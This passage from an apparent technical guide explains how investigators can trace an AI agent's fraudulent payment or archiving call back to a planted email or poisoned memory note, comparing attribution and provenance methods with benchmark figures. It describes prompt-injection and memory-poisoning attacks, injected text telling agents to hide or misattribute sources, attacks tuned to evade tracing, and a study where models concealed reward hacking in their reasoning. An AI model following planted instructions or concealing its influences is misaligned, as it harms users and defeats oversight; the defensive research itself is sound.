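In the Northfield case, if the assistant cited P4, $J$ would contain P4, and the investigator could report that the assistant named the email and that the email contains account B. If it cited the invoice, P1, $J$ would be empty because P1 contains account A, and the assistant's explanation would be false. Neither lookup result would show which passage the model relied on. Yun and colleagues separately tried to test this by removing text, but they had only one eligible case and the test was inconclusive.

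Some of their other runs show that a missing citation doesn't rule a passage out as the source of a call. In tests with published attack texts, four of 54 attacked runs ended in an incident that met the study's criteria for a traceable source. In all four, the agent's citations for the harmful action left out the document containing the attack, although in two of the runs the agent had cited that document earlier.

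### Reasons a model leaves out

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that reading this reasoning can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than looking at actions and outputs alone. For T4, the reasoning may be the only place where the assistant mentions why it archived the thread.

But the agent's reasoning can leave out what influenced the call. Yun and colleagues cite two studies of such omissions, by Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2025. Both teams gave models questions with a hint or bias towards a particular answer, and found that models often followed the hint or bias without mentioning it. A planted sentence in an email could influence a model in the same way.

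Training can make an agent's account of its own actions less reliable. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to an excerpt quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), solutions showed 26% more signs of reward hacking (using a shortcut to score well without doing the task properly), while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure was probably the cause.

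A small experiment on shortcuts can't tell us how often a deployed agent hides the influence of an email. Still, the final figure gives a sense of how little silence proves. Suppose a model fails to mention an influential passage 36.4% of the time and never mentions one that had no influence. An investigator who thinks there is an even chance that P6 influenced the payment, and then finds no mention of P6, should lower the estimate only to

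$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.364}{0.5 \times 0.364 + 0.5} \approx 27\%.$$

The real figure depends on the model, and a company usually can't know how its provider trained the model. Models also differ in how well they can control their reasoning text. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than all current models, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

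An attacker can tell the agent not to mention the attack text, as the EchoLeak email did, or to credit a harmless document instead. Yun and colleagues' campaign included both kinds of instruction, but the second remains untested because the attack text never reached the agent in any of the 214 completed runs assigned to it.

Reasoning that mentions a retrieved passage is more useful than reasoning that doesn't, but the mention still needs checking. The company should save the reasoning it receives, label it as model-generated, and note whether the provider supplied the full version or a summary. If the reasoning before T4 includes "the email asks me to archive the thread after payment", the investigator can confirm that P4 contains that request and test P4 first.

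## Testing which passage caused a call

A matching account number or a line in the agent's reasoning gives an investigator a passage to suspect. To test whether that passage mattered, the investigator can rerun the recorded model call without it and see whether the agent still makes the same tool call. Some defences, including AttriGuard (He et al.), make a similar comparison before allowing a tool call. After an incident, the investigator has time to repeat the comparison often enough to see how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance.

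### The leave-one-out score

The simplest measure is the leave-one-out score. If $X$ is the full input to the model call and $X \setminus p$ is the same input without passage $p$, then

$$\text{score}(p) = P(\text{call} \mid X) - P(\text{call} \mid X \setminus p).$$

A score near 1 means the call almost always happens with the passage and almost never without it. A score near 0 means removing this one passage barely changes how often the call happens. The score is negative if removing the passage makes the call more likely. For instance, the Northfield invoice gives account A, so removing it might make a payment to account B more likely.

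The result depends on what counts as the same call. For T3 there are three obvious definitions:

- **Same tool:** any use of `send_money` counts.
- **Same tool and recipient:** only a payment to account B counts.
- **Identical arguments:** the recipient, the amount and every other argument must match.

For T3, the best definition of the same call is one with the same tool and recipient. Counting any use of `send_money` is too loose. Without the fraudulent account number, the assistant would probably still use `send_money` to pay account A, so the score would be zero even though the passages had determined where the money went. Requiring identical arguments is too strict, because a payment to account B with a different reference line would count as a different call. For T4, the tool alone is enough, since the user never asked the assistant to archive anything. The investigator should choose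 the definition before running any replays, to avoid picking the one that gives the expected answer.

An investigator with access to the model's weights can compute the probability of the recorded call by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) also scores a selected part of a response, given everything the model wrote before it. For T3, that part could be the digits of the account number. The score would show which passage supplied the number, but not why the model decided to pay. Without token probabilities, the investigator has to replay the call many times and count how often the model produces it again.

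### Two passages that can each cause the payment

Suppose the investigator replays T3 under four conditions, 20 times each. Every replay starts from the recorded input and continues until the assistant makes a payment or gives up. The mailbox, files and bank are simulated, so no real money moves.

| Input | Payments to account B | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18 of 20 | 0.90 |
| Without P4, the email | 17 of 20 | 0.85 |
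| Without P6, the note | 16 of 20 | 0.80 |
| Without both | 1 of 20 | 0.05 |

The leave-one-out scores are 0.05 for the email and 0.10 for the note. Both are within sampling noise. The standard error of the email's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{20} + \frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20}} \approx 0.10,$$

or twice the score itself. A true difference of 0.05 would need about 350 replays per condition to reach twice its standard error. But even exact scores would be misleading here, because each passage is enough on its own and removing one leaves the other in place. Removing both lowers the rate by 0.85, about ten times the standard error of that difference. An investigator who tested the passages only one at a time would wrongly clear them both.

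The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, handles this case better. It averages what a passage adds over every order in which the passages could enter the input. For $n$ passages, with $v(R)$ the probability of the call when the set $R$ is present, the value of passage $p$ is

$$\phi(p) = \sum_{R \,\not\ni\, p} \frac{|R|!\,(n-|R|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(R \cup \{p\}) - v(R)\big).$$

If only the email and the note vary, they can be added in two orders. The email adds $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$ when it comes first and $0.90 - 0.85 = 0.05$ when it comes second, for an average of 0.40. The note adds 0.80 when it comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, for an average of 0.45. The two averages sum to the whole drop of 0.85. The difference of 0.05 between them has a standard error of about 0.12, so the investigator can't conclude that the note mattered more than the email.

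Shapley values can't replace the four counts, though. Suppose that either passage alone had produced a payment to account B in only 1 of 20 replays, and both together in 18. The values would be 0.425 each, almost the same as before, but deleting the email would stop the fraud because the assistant would need both passages. In the table, either passage is enough, so the company has to delete both.

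The one payment made with both passages removed also needs an explanation, because a model can't guess an account number. In that replay, the assistant searched the mail again before paying, and the simulated mailbox returned the email. The investigator therefore has to remove a passage from the simulated tools as well as from the input. The replays that removed only the email may have the same fault.

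T4 gives a much clearer result. The assistant archives the thread in 19 of 20 replays with everything present and in 0 of 20 without the email, so the email's leave-one-out score is 0.95. Zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, which is still far below 95%.

### Reducing the number of replays

Testing every combination of six passages takes 64 conditions, or 1,280 replays at 20 each, and testing every combination of 100 is impossible. Removing one passage at a time takes fewer replays, but it misses cases like T3 and produces false alarms. If the assistant pays account B 90% of the time, about two of every 50 irrelevant passages will seem to matter because, by chance, the assistant pays B in 15 or fewer of the 20 replays without them. The investigator should repeat the test with fresh replays for any passage that stands out.

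ContextCite removes many passages at once:

1. Include or leave out each passage at random, and repeat this $n$ times.
2. Each time, compute the probability $p$ of the original output and convert it to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts this number from which passages were present. The weight of each passage is its score.

The regression is sparse, so it sets most weights to zero, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few parts of the input. In one example, they used 32 random removals for an input of 98 sentences, where removing each sentence separately would take 98. The method can also detect passages that duplicate each other, because one of them is missing about half the time. With the plain rates from T3, the regression weights would equal the Shapley values, 0.40 and 0.45, but the fitted line would predict a 107.5%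 chance of the payment with both passages present. The logarithm in step 2 rules out such impossible values.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, search a long input by repeatedly discarding the parts that seem not to matter. Suppose an investigator wants the five most influential of 200 passages:

1. Divide the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group as if it were a single passage, for instance with Shapley values.
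3. Keep the five groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Split each remaining group in half, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until each group is a single passage.

This takes six rounds and 58 group scores instead of 200 passage scores. However, the search may discard an influential passage in an early round because the large group containing it scored low. Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM finds every responsible passage if it looks for enough passages and the output appears either exactly when at least one responsible passage is present or exactly when all of them are. Real agents are less consistent; even with both passages present, the assistant paid account B in only 18 of 20 replays.

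TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions. The email adds 0.75 to the chance of the payment when the note is absent but only 0.05 when the note is present, and the small figure would pull down a full average. TracLLM scores each passage by its Shapley value, by leave-one-out, and by a test of the passage on its own, then takes the highest of the three scores.

### Reading attention instead of replaying

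Replays are slow because the model has to process the input again for every combination. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, which the model computes anyway. As a language model processes text, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much that token contributes to the model's representation of the current one. AttnTrace feeds the input and the recorded output through the model and averages the weights from the output's tokens to each input token, over all heads and layers.

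A plain average over a whole passage works less well, for two reasons. Most of the attention falls on a few tokens, often punctuation marks, and the rest is largely noise. Also, the weights in each head sum to one, so passages that push towards the same output divide the attention between them. AttnTrace therefore averages only the five tokens with the highest weights in each passage, and repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages. If $a_i$ is the average attention to token $i$ and $C_b$ is subset $b$, the score of passage $p$ is

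$$\text{score}(p) = \frac{1}{30}\sum_{b:\, p \in C_b} e_b(p), \qquad e_b(p) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \in \text{top five of } p} a_i.$$

Each subset would contain two of the six Northfield passages. The email would appear in about ten of the 30 subsets, but only about two of those would also contain the note, so the two passages could seldom influence the same call.

### How well these methods find planted text

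Both teams, which share three members, ran the same two tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In one, they picked five random places in documents averaging about 11,000 words, inserted an instruction to give a wrong answer at each place, and divided each document into 100-word passages. In the other, an attack called PoisonedRAG planted up to five false texts among 50 retrieved ones. Each method selected five passages. Precision is the share of the selected passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of the malicious passages that the method selected.

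| Method | Inserted instructions: precision / recall | Seconds | False texts: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 / 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley values, estimated | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170.2 |
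| Each passage on its own | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |

Leave-one-out does badly for the same reason as in T3, because when an attacker has planted five copies, removing one leaves four that can still trigger the call. Recall stays below 1 in the first test partly because an instruction can be split across two passages, so there are often more than five passages to find.

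Testing each passage on its own matches TracLLM in the first test and takes about a hundredth of the time, so an investigator could start there. But it fails when an attack needs two texts together. Wang and colleagues tried TracLLM on a pair in which one text contained Bob's favourite phrase and the other contained an instruction to output it. TracLLM's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for testing each passage alone. AttnTrace's recall on the same kind of attack was 0.98.

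The researchers also checked the results by removing the named passages and running the model again. With three inserted instructions, removing the five passages TracLLM named cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%, and removing the five AttnTrace named cut it to 1%. This is the most useful step for an investigator to copy because it tests the named passages together, which avoids the weakness of leave-one-out.

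The test closest to the Northfield note used AgentPoison, an attack that plants records in an agent's memory. The agent handled health records, and three of the 50 memories it retrieved were malicious. Each tracing method had to name five memories, so the highest possible precision was 0.60. Both TracLLM and the faster AttnTrace reached that precision, with a recall of 1.0. Removing the five memories each method named lowered the attack's success rate from 93% to 0% for TracLLM and to 3% for AttnTrace.

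Wang and colleagues also tried to defeat AttnTrace by optimising malicious text to attract little attention. The attack still worked on the model, but AttnTrace identified the text every time in a test of 50 questions. It did less well when the attacker split an instruction into four pieces, with precision of 0.78 and recall of 0.87 on the documents in the first test.

AttnTrace needs a model's attention weights, which the providers of closed models don't release. To trace GPT-5's answers, AttnTrace used Llama 3.1 8B as a substitute. This method found 92% of the inserted instructions, and removing the passages it identified lowered the attack's success rate from 60% to zero. Llama's attention weights can be used to pick a short list of passages to test on GPT-5, but they aren't evidence of what happened inside GPT-5.

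Apart from AgentPoison, nearly all of these results come from question answering. They measure whether a method finds text the researchers planted, in cases where the attack had succeeded. Someone investigating a tool call often can't be sure there was an attack.

### Methods for agent actions

Two papers from 2026 address tool calls and other agent actions directly. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, replay the run from the beginning, adding one step at a time, and record how much each step raises the log-probability of the final action:

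$$g_i = \log P(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log P(a \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

Here $a$ is the action and $C_i$ is the $i$th step, such as a tool result or a retrieved memory. This method needs only one pass per step and follows the order of events, but the credit each step gets depends on that order. In the Northfield run, the note came before the email. If the rates from the replays applied, the note would raise the chance of paying account B from 0.05 to 0.85, and the email would add only 0.05 more. A Shapley value would instead average each step's contribution over all possible orders.

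The second stage partly makes up for this by scoring single sentences within the influential steps. It sums the drop in the action's log-probability when a sentence is removed and a "hold" score, which compares the action's log-probability given that sentence alone with its log-probability given the full context. A sentence that duplicates another has a small drop but a good hold score. Qian and colleagues demonstrated the method on eight runs they had constructed with Llama 3.1 70B. In one, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method traced the recommendation to an earlier message in which the user said an expensive laptop had paid for itself.

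Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, start from the fact that one action can raise several questions. For a cancelled flight, the reason for cancelling may be in the company's policy and the booking number in the customer's message. Their method therefore takes a question as input, such as where a particular argument came from. It then works in four steps:

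1. Describe an alternative action that lacks the detail in question, such as a payment without that account number.
2. Ask a small open model to choose between the real action and the alternative, twice, with the labels swapped.
3. Compute how sensitive the choice is to each token of the history, using the model's gradients.
4. Give more weight to tokens related to the question, and add up the scores for each step.

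This method takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with about 41 forward passes for leave-one-out and 64 for ContextCite. On 1,041 questions about the actions of GPT-4.1 agents, using Granite 3.3 2B for all three methods, it ranked the correct source first in 57% of cases, compared with 32% for leave-one-out and 38% for ContextCite. With Qwen3.5 2B, leave-one-out did better, at 45% compared with 38% for this method. A system that combined three small models reached 64.5%, slightly above the 60.4% from asking Claude Sonnet 4.6 to read the whole history, and took about half the time.

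Liu and colleagues' method still ranks the wrong source first for more than a third of the questions. They also state that it traces the visible history and does not establish causes inside the acting model. Like AttnTrace with a substitute model, it is best used to decide which passages to replay first.

### What else a removal changes

Taking out a passage removes everything in it, which can make the result misleading. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem with tools removed from a database agent. One tool translated the agent's requests into database queries, and its output was also the only place where the agent could see the real names of tables and columns. Removing the tool lowered one model's success rate by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers then replaced the tool with a simple lookup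 of the names. Success was 18.3 points higher with the lookup than with the original tool, and 24.9 points higher than with neither. In the original tool, the harm from translating requests had cancelled out most of the benefit of showing the names.

The email in T4 raises the same problem. It contains the request to archive the thread, but it also appears to be the only place in the recorded input where the assistant could find the thread's number. Deleting the email removes both, and the loss of either would explain the 0 of 20 result equally well. To distinguish these explanations, the investigator should keep the email and delete only the sentence about archiving.

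Length can matter as well. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what makes Qwen3 8B call a tool instead of answering in words. Replacing the tool descriptions with other text of the same length had an effect between those of keeping and deleting them, so both content and length made a difference. They also collected 500 pairs of prompts in which changing one verb, such as "write" to "discuss", switched the model from calling a tool to answering directly. Because replacement text can itself affect the result, trying several replacements is safer than relying on one.

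For the Northfield email, the investigator could use these variations:

| Change | What the result helps to show |
|---|---|
| Delete the email | Whether anything in it mattered |
| Replace it with an ordinary email of the same length | Whether the effect remains when the input is no shorter |
| Delete only the request to archive | Whether that sentence led to T4 |
| Change account B to an unused account C in the email only | Whether the assistant takes the number from the email or from the note |

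The last variation tests which passage supplied the account number, which neither the search for account B nor the Shapley values could show. If the assistant pays account C in most replays, it is taking the number from the email. The investigator should then make the same change in the note instead, to check that the assistant doesn't just prefer an unfamiliar number. Even so, this test makes the two passages disagree, and their agreement in the original run may have helped cause the original call.

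Information from a removed passage can remain in the input if the agent repeated it earlier. If the agent wrote "Northfield now uses account B" after reading the email, that sentence stays when the email is removed. The investigator should search the shortened input for the account number before replaying it.

### Replays that differ from the original run

A fair replay uses the same model version, settings, instructions and tool descriptions as the original. Even then, a hosted model can respond differently each time. Yun and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used a fixed seed where the provider allowed it, but they note that this doesn't guarantee identical results. Providers can also change the systems that run a model, so it is better to alternate between the full and the shortened input than to run all the replays of one first. Any change then affects both equally.

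Providers also retire models, so if the Northfield fraud comes to light months later, the version that made the payment may no longer be available. Replays on its successor can help prevent another payment but are only indirect evidence about the first one. A company that expects a dispute should run its replays as soon as it discovers the incident.

The investigator also has to decide how much of the run to repeat. Replaying only the model call behind T3 keeps the earlier steps fixed and measures the email's effect on that one decision. Starting again from the mail search also captures indirect effects, such as the email leading the assistant to open a different file. But a longer replay needs simulated tools that can respond to calls the agent didn't make in the original run. If the assistant now asks the bank for a list of past payees, the simulated tool has no recorded answer and must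 invent one, which may influence the outcome more than the email did.

A removal test can be inconclusive because the original action doesn't always recur, even when nothing is removed. This happened in the test by Yun and colleagues, which had only one eligible case. The incident recurred in 0 of 2 replays with the source removed and 0 of 2 unchanged replays, so the test couldn't show whether removing the source made the action less likely. Two replays also give little evidence of how common the action is, since a call with a 50% chance of recurring would be absent from both a quarter of the time.

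More replays help, but they may not be enough if the original call was unlikely. Investigators look into actions because they happened, however unlikely they were. If the model had a 5% chance of making a call, there is a 36% chance that the call won't recur in any of 20 unchanged replays.

### What each result allows an investigator to say

| Result | Supported statement | Still open |
|---|---|---|
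| Positive: the call becomes much rarer without the passage | The passage influenced this call in replays with this model and setup | Which part of the passage mattered, and whether the call also needed other passages |
| Null: the call recurs about as often without the passage | Removing this passage alone had no effect large enough for the test to detect | Whether another passage has the same effect, and whether a smaller effect exists |
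| Unreproducible: the call rarely or never recurs with the full input | The replays could not measure the passage's influence | Whether the passage influenced the original call |

A positive result shows that the call depended on a passage, but not that the passage is to blame. Removing the user's request to pay the invoice would also stop the payment, even though the request is not the source of the fraud.

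If a test finds no effect, the investigator should report the number of replays and the smallest effect that many replays could have detected. Before ruling out a passage as the cause, the investigator should also test removing it along with every other passage that contains the same value or makes the same request. In the Northfield case, that means removing both the email and the note, which takes only 20 more replays.

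Even if the replays don't reproduce the call, the input list still proves that the assistant had the email, and the search still shows that account B was in it. The investigator can report both facts and say that the email's influence on the payment is unknown. If the model's weights are available, the investigator can also compute the probability of the recorded call with and without the email, which may reveal a difference too small to show up in 20 replays.

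## Following influence through memory, summaries and other agents

Replays can show that P6, the note in the agent's memory, made the assistant more likely to use account B, but not where the account number in the note came from. Suppose that on 9 November, a week before the payment, the clerk asked the assistant to sort the morning's mail. One message, P0, came from the same sender as P4 and mentioned that Northfield now used account B. The assistant saved this as a note and made no payments that day.

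Tracing fails when a model writes new text from old text, as it does when it saves a memory, summarises a long conversation or briefs another agent. The new text looks like the model's own work and has no link to what the model had read.

### Tracing the note back to an email

To reconnect P6 to P0, the program has to save three records:

| Record | When | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Passages read | 9 November | The input list of the model call that requested the note, including P0 |
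| Write | 9 November | `note-88`, version 1, its hash, and the identifier of that model call |
| Retrieval | 16 November | `note-88`, version 1, which entered the payment run as P6 |

The program assigns the identifier `note-88` when the note is written, stores the input list under it, and copies it into the entry for P6, which links that entry to the note's inputs. A matching hash would be enough if the note never changed, but memory systems often merge and rewrite notes, so each new version should keep the identifier and list its own sources.

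An investigator can now trace P6 to the write, find the write's input list, and search that list for account B's number. If only P0 contains the number, the investigator can replay the write with and without P0, as with a payment.

This link also helps interpret the earlier replays of T3, in which payments to account B became rare only when both the email and the note were missing. If the assistant would not have written the note without P0, both passages come from one sender, so grouping passages by origin before testing them is useful.

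In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues recommend that each memory write also record how the agent produced the text, for instance by copying, summarising or inferring. Every memory system they reviewed at least partly supported tracking writes and retrievals, but none fully handled conflicting memories or checked a memory against evidence. Such a check might have caught P6, which contradicts the company's payment record, P2.

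### Summaries that replace the conversation

Compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary, can remove the text that a tool call needs to be traced to, even within a single run. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that it cuts 90–99% of the tokens, with no guarantee that the model keeps the same details each time. The summary becomes the agent's only record of that part of the conversation and, as *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out, also the input to the next summary. An account number can therefore pass through several summaries after the email it came from is gone.

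The summary can look like the user's own words. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) documents 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the program inserted the model's summary as a user message. An investigator who found account B in such a message might conclude that the clerk had typed it.

Fei and colleagues studied security tools that read the user's request to decide what an agent may do. In one test, the user had named the account for the rent, an attacker's notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay. When the tool read a model-written summary, it permitted payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. It never permitted this when it read the user's own messages. The summarising models usually marked planted instructions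 as suspicious, but rarely marked an account number written as ordinary data.

A better summary can't solve this in general. Let $p_L$ be the chance that a system accepts an account from a legitimate record, and $p_A$ the chance that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. For any system that sees only the text, Fei and colleagues prove that

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A).$$

$P_L$ and $P_A$ are the probability distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If an attacker imitates a genuine change-of-bank notice perfectly, the system will accept both equally often. The program therefore has to record the author of each passage when the passage arrives.

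Their solution is to authenticate each user message on arrival and carry it unchanged through every compaction. The security tool reads only these messages, while the agent still reads the summary. When they repeated 40 attacked runs with this protection, no attacker action succeeded. For attribution, the input list should likewise label the summary as model-written.

### How NeuroTaint restores the link

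NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, combines text matching and a removal test with stored lineage. It analyses finished runs, using a list of which tools are sources and which are sinks, and a log of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and memory operations.

NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph with a node for each tool call. Labels on the graph identify the source event that a piece of text came from, with a confidence between 0 and 1. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the labels beside the stored text, and at the end of the session it saves the whole graph. If a later session retrieves the text, its labels come back too. When the agent then uses a sink, such as `send_money`, NeuroTaint looks for content from the labelled sources in the arguments:

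1. **Marker:** NeuroTaint adds a unique code to the text a source returns, and checks whether the code reappears.
2. **Shared characters:** It divides the length of the longest common subsequence by the length of the shorter text. A ratio of 0.15 or more is normally a match.
3. **Similar meaning:** It compares embeddings, with a threshold of 0.60, or 0.85 for text retrieved from memory.
4. **Fragments:** It splits a long source into chunks and compares each one, so that a single planted paragraph doesn't get lost in a long page.

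The marker has to be set up in advance because the program adds it while the agent runs, and it also changes what the model reads. The second check seems too loose for account numbers. Two matching digits out of eight give a ratio of 0.25, so the invoice with account A would almost certainly match a payment to account B.

If none of these checks finds a match, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. This only predicts the agent's behavior, so it is weaker evidence than replaying the agent repeatedly. NeuroTaint also replaces one source at a time, so, like leave-one-out scores, it can miss two passages that are each enough to trigger the call.

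### What TaintBench measured

Cai and colleagues knew of no benchmark that labelled whether source text had reached a sink, so they built TaintBench. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. Half are designed so that source text reaches or influences the sink, and half so that it doesn't. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and took the majority result.

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.928. FIDES, Microsoft's label-based defence, scored 0.522. The first five rows below count the flows each system found, and the last two count its false alarms.

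| Type of scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| Flow across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit influence | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Other flows | 28 | 27 | 10 |
| Same topic, but no flow | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| Other scenarios without a flow | 186 | 2 | 97 |

FIDES found only five of the 30 flows across sessions because its labels disappear when a session ends. This result is the most relevant to P6, and it supports saving labels with the memory.

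The overall comparison makes NeuroTaint look better than it should, because FIDES is a weak baseline here. FIDES was built to block calls, not to trace them, and its F1 is well below the 0.667 that a program would get by flagging all 400 scenarios. FIDES also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, and without those four its F1 would be about 0.58.

The benchmark and NeuroTaint also have the same authors, and the scenarios follow the three types of flow that NeuroTaint was designed to find. Two authors reviewed the scenarios before anyone computed the scores. But Cai and colleagues mention a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If these are the scenarios without a flow, the detector was given information that a real investigator wouldn't have.

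NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink shared only a topic. This would be a problem in the Northfield case, where most passages are about the same supplier. The benchmark's labels also describe what each scenario was meant to do, not what happened in a particular run. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547, probably in part because that model refused some attacks that the benchmark still counts as flows.

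The analysis adds 0.25 seconds per execution unit on average, and each question about implicit influence uses about 457 tokens. This overhead is low enough that a company could run the analysis on every payment and have a person check the results.

### Signed lineage in MemLineage

NeuroTaint's labels have no cryptographic protection, so an intruder who can write to the agent's memory could change them. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a memory system that signs each entry together with its label. The signature covers the text, its writer, the time, a hash of the context in which the agent wrote it, a trust level, and the entries it came from. The system also keeps an append-only log of hashes, where deleting an entry leaves a permanent marker.

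Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the new entry. The system can give every passage in the context a weight of 1, ask a second model to score them, or use attention weights. The trust levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for text from outside, and a new entry $c$ gets

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \,\in\, \text{parents}(c)} \mathbf{1}[\,w(p,c) > \tau\,] \cdot \text{trust}(p).$$

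The entry therefore takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Suppose the parents of `note-88` are the clerk's request (level 0, weight 0.5) and P0 (level 3, weight 0.8). If $\tau$ is 0.3, both parents count, so the note gets level 3 even though the agent wrote and signed it.

The agent may still read the note and use it to answer questions. Before a sensitive call, MemLineage checks the memory entries that the call's parameters mention and which sources the company accepts for each parameter. It can then allow the call, refuse it, ask the user, retry without the untrusted text, or replace the bad value. For T3, it could replace account B with account A from P2 if the company accepts its own payment records as a source for recipients. MemLineage would probably not stop a note that only persuades the assistant to archive a thread, because none of the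 note's content would appear in the parameters.

In a scripted test of three memory attacks, all three succeeded without a defence, two against signatures alone, and none against MemLineage. The test had no live model, so it shows that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how often real attacks would fail. In a small test with GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent made the harmful call in 5 of 20 runs (25%) without a defence and in none with MemLineage. The 95% confidence interval for the rate with MemLineage extends to 16%. Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds, not counting any model that scores the parents.

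MemLineage's main weakness is that missing evidence counts as trust. If no parent has a weight above $\tau$, the new entry is trusted. An attack can therefore get through if the program fails to record P0 as a parent, or if the scoring model gives P0 a weight of only 0.2. Long chains have the same problem. If the first weight is 0.9 and each later one is 30% lower, the fifth is

$$0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22,$$

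which is below 0.3, so the warning disappears at the fifth rewriting. Ouyang and Hou offer a stricter setting that refuses sensitive calls based on memories without parents, but it also blocks a legitimate reminder that the user saved directly.

### Handing work to another agent

Suppose the company had split the assistant's work between two agents, one that reads mail and one that makes payments. The mail agent reads P4 and tells the payments agent to pay Northfield at account B. The payments agent's input list then contains the mail agent's message but no email, so an investigator who has only the payments agent's trace can follow the payment back only as far as the mail agent.

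A common graph for both agents would let the investigator continue. W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium for describing where data came from, has three main kinds of node. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that happened, and an agent is the person or program responsible. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend the standard with types for AI agents, their tools, model calls, prompts and responses. Their graph can hold several AI agents alongside ordinary software tasks. The route from the original Northfield payment back to P0 could look like this:

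| From | PROV relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| T3, the payment | `wasInformedBy` | M3, the model call behind it |
| M3 | `used` | `note-88`, which it received as P6 |
| `note-88` | `wasGeneratedBy` | The write on 9 November |
| The write | `wasInformedBy` | The model call that requested it |
| That model call | `used` | P0, the earlier email |

PROV-AGENT treats the prompt as one entity, so the company would have to add the passages as separate entities to get this route. Even then, `used` means only that the model received a passage.

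Souza and colleagues built the system for a planned metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent running GPT-4o chooses the settings for each layer. Each choice influences the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. They demonstrate five kinds of query, including one that traces a faulty decision back to its origin and forward to everything it affected. The forward search would also help the company, which needs to find any other notes or payments that derive from P0. The evaluation is preliminary and doesn't measure how accurately the graph identifies causes.

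Wang and colleagues' survey also covers research on finding the agent responsible for a failure. AgenTracer does this by replaying runs with changes and by inserting faults. In the two-agent case, such a method might correctly identify the mail agent without identifying the email.

The message between the agents should therefore record where its contents came from. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends one log entry for every handoff, and its example entry includes a field showing that an instruction came from retrieved content. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) describes handoffs that pass references to unchangeable records, which the recipient must check for itself. If the message included a reference to P4, the payments agent's program could trace the account number to an unverified sender and refuse the payment.

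### What must cross an organisational boundary

If the second agent belongs to the bank, it can't open the company's records, and the company shouldn't send the bank its mail. But some information has to travel with the request:

- a shared trace identifier
- the verified identity of the agent making the request, and of the person or organisation whose authority it is using
- a signature on the exact message, including the account number
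- a label for where the account number came from, such as "external, unverified"

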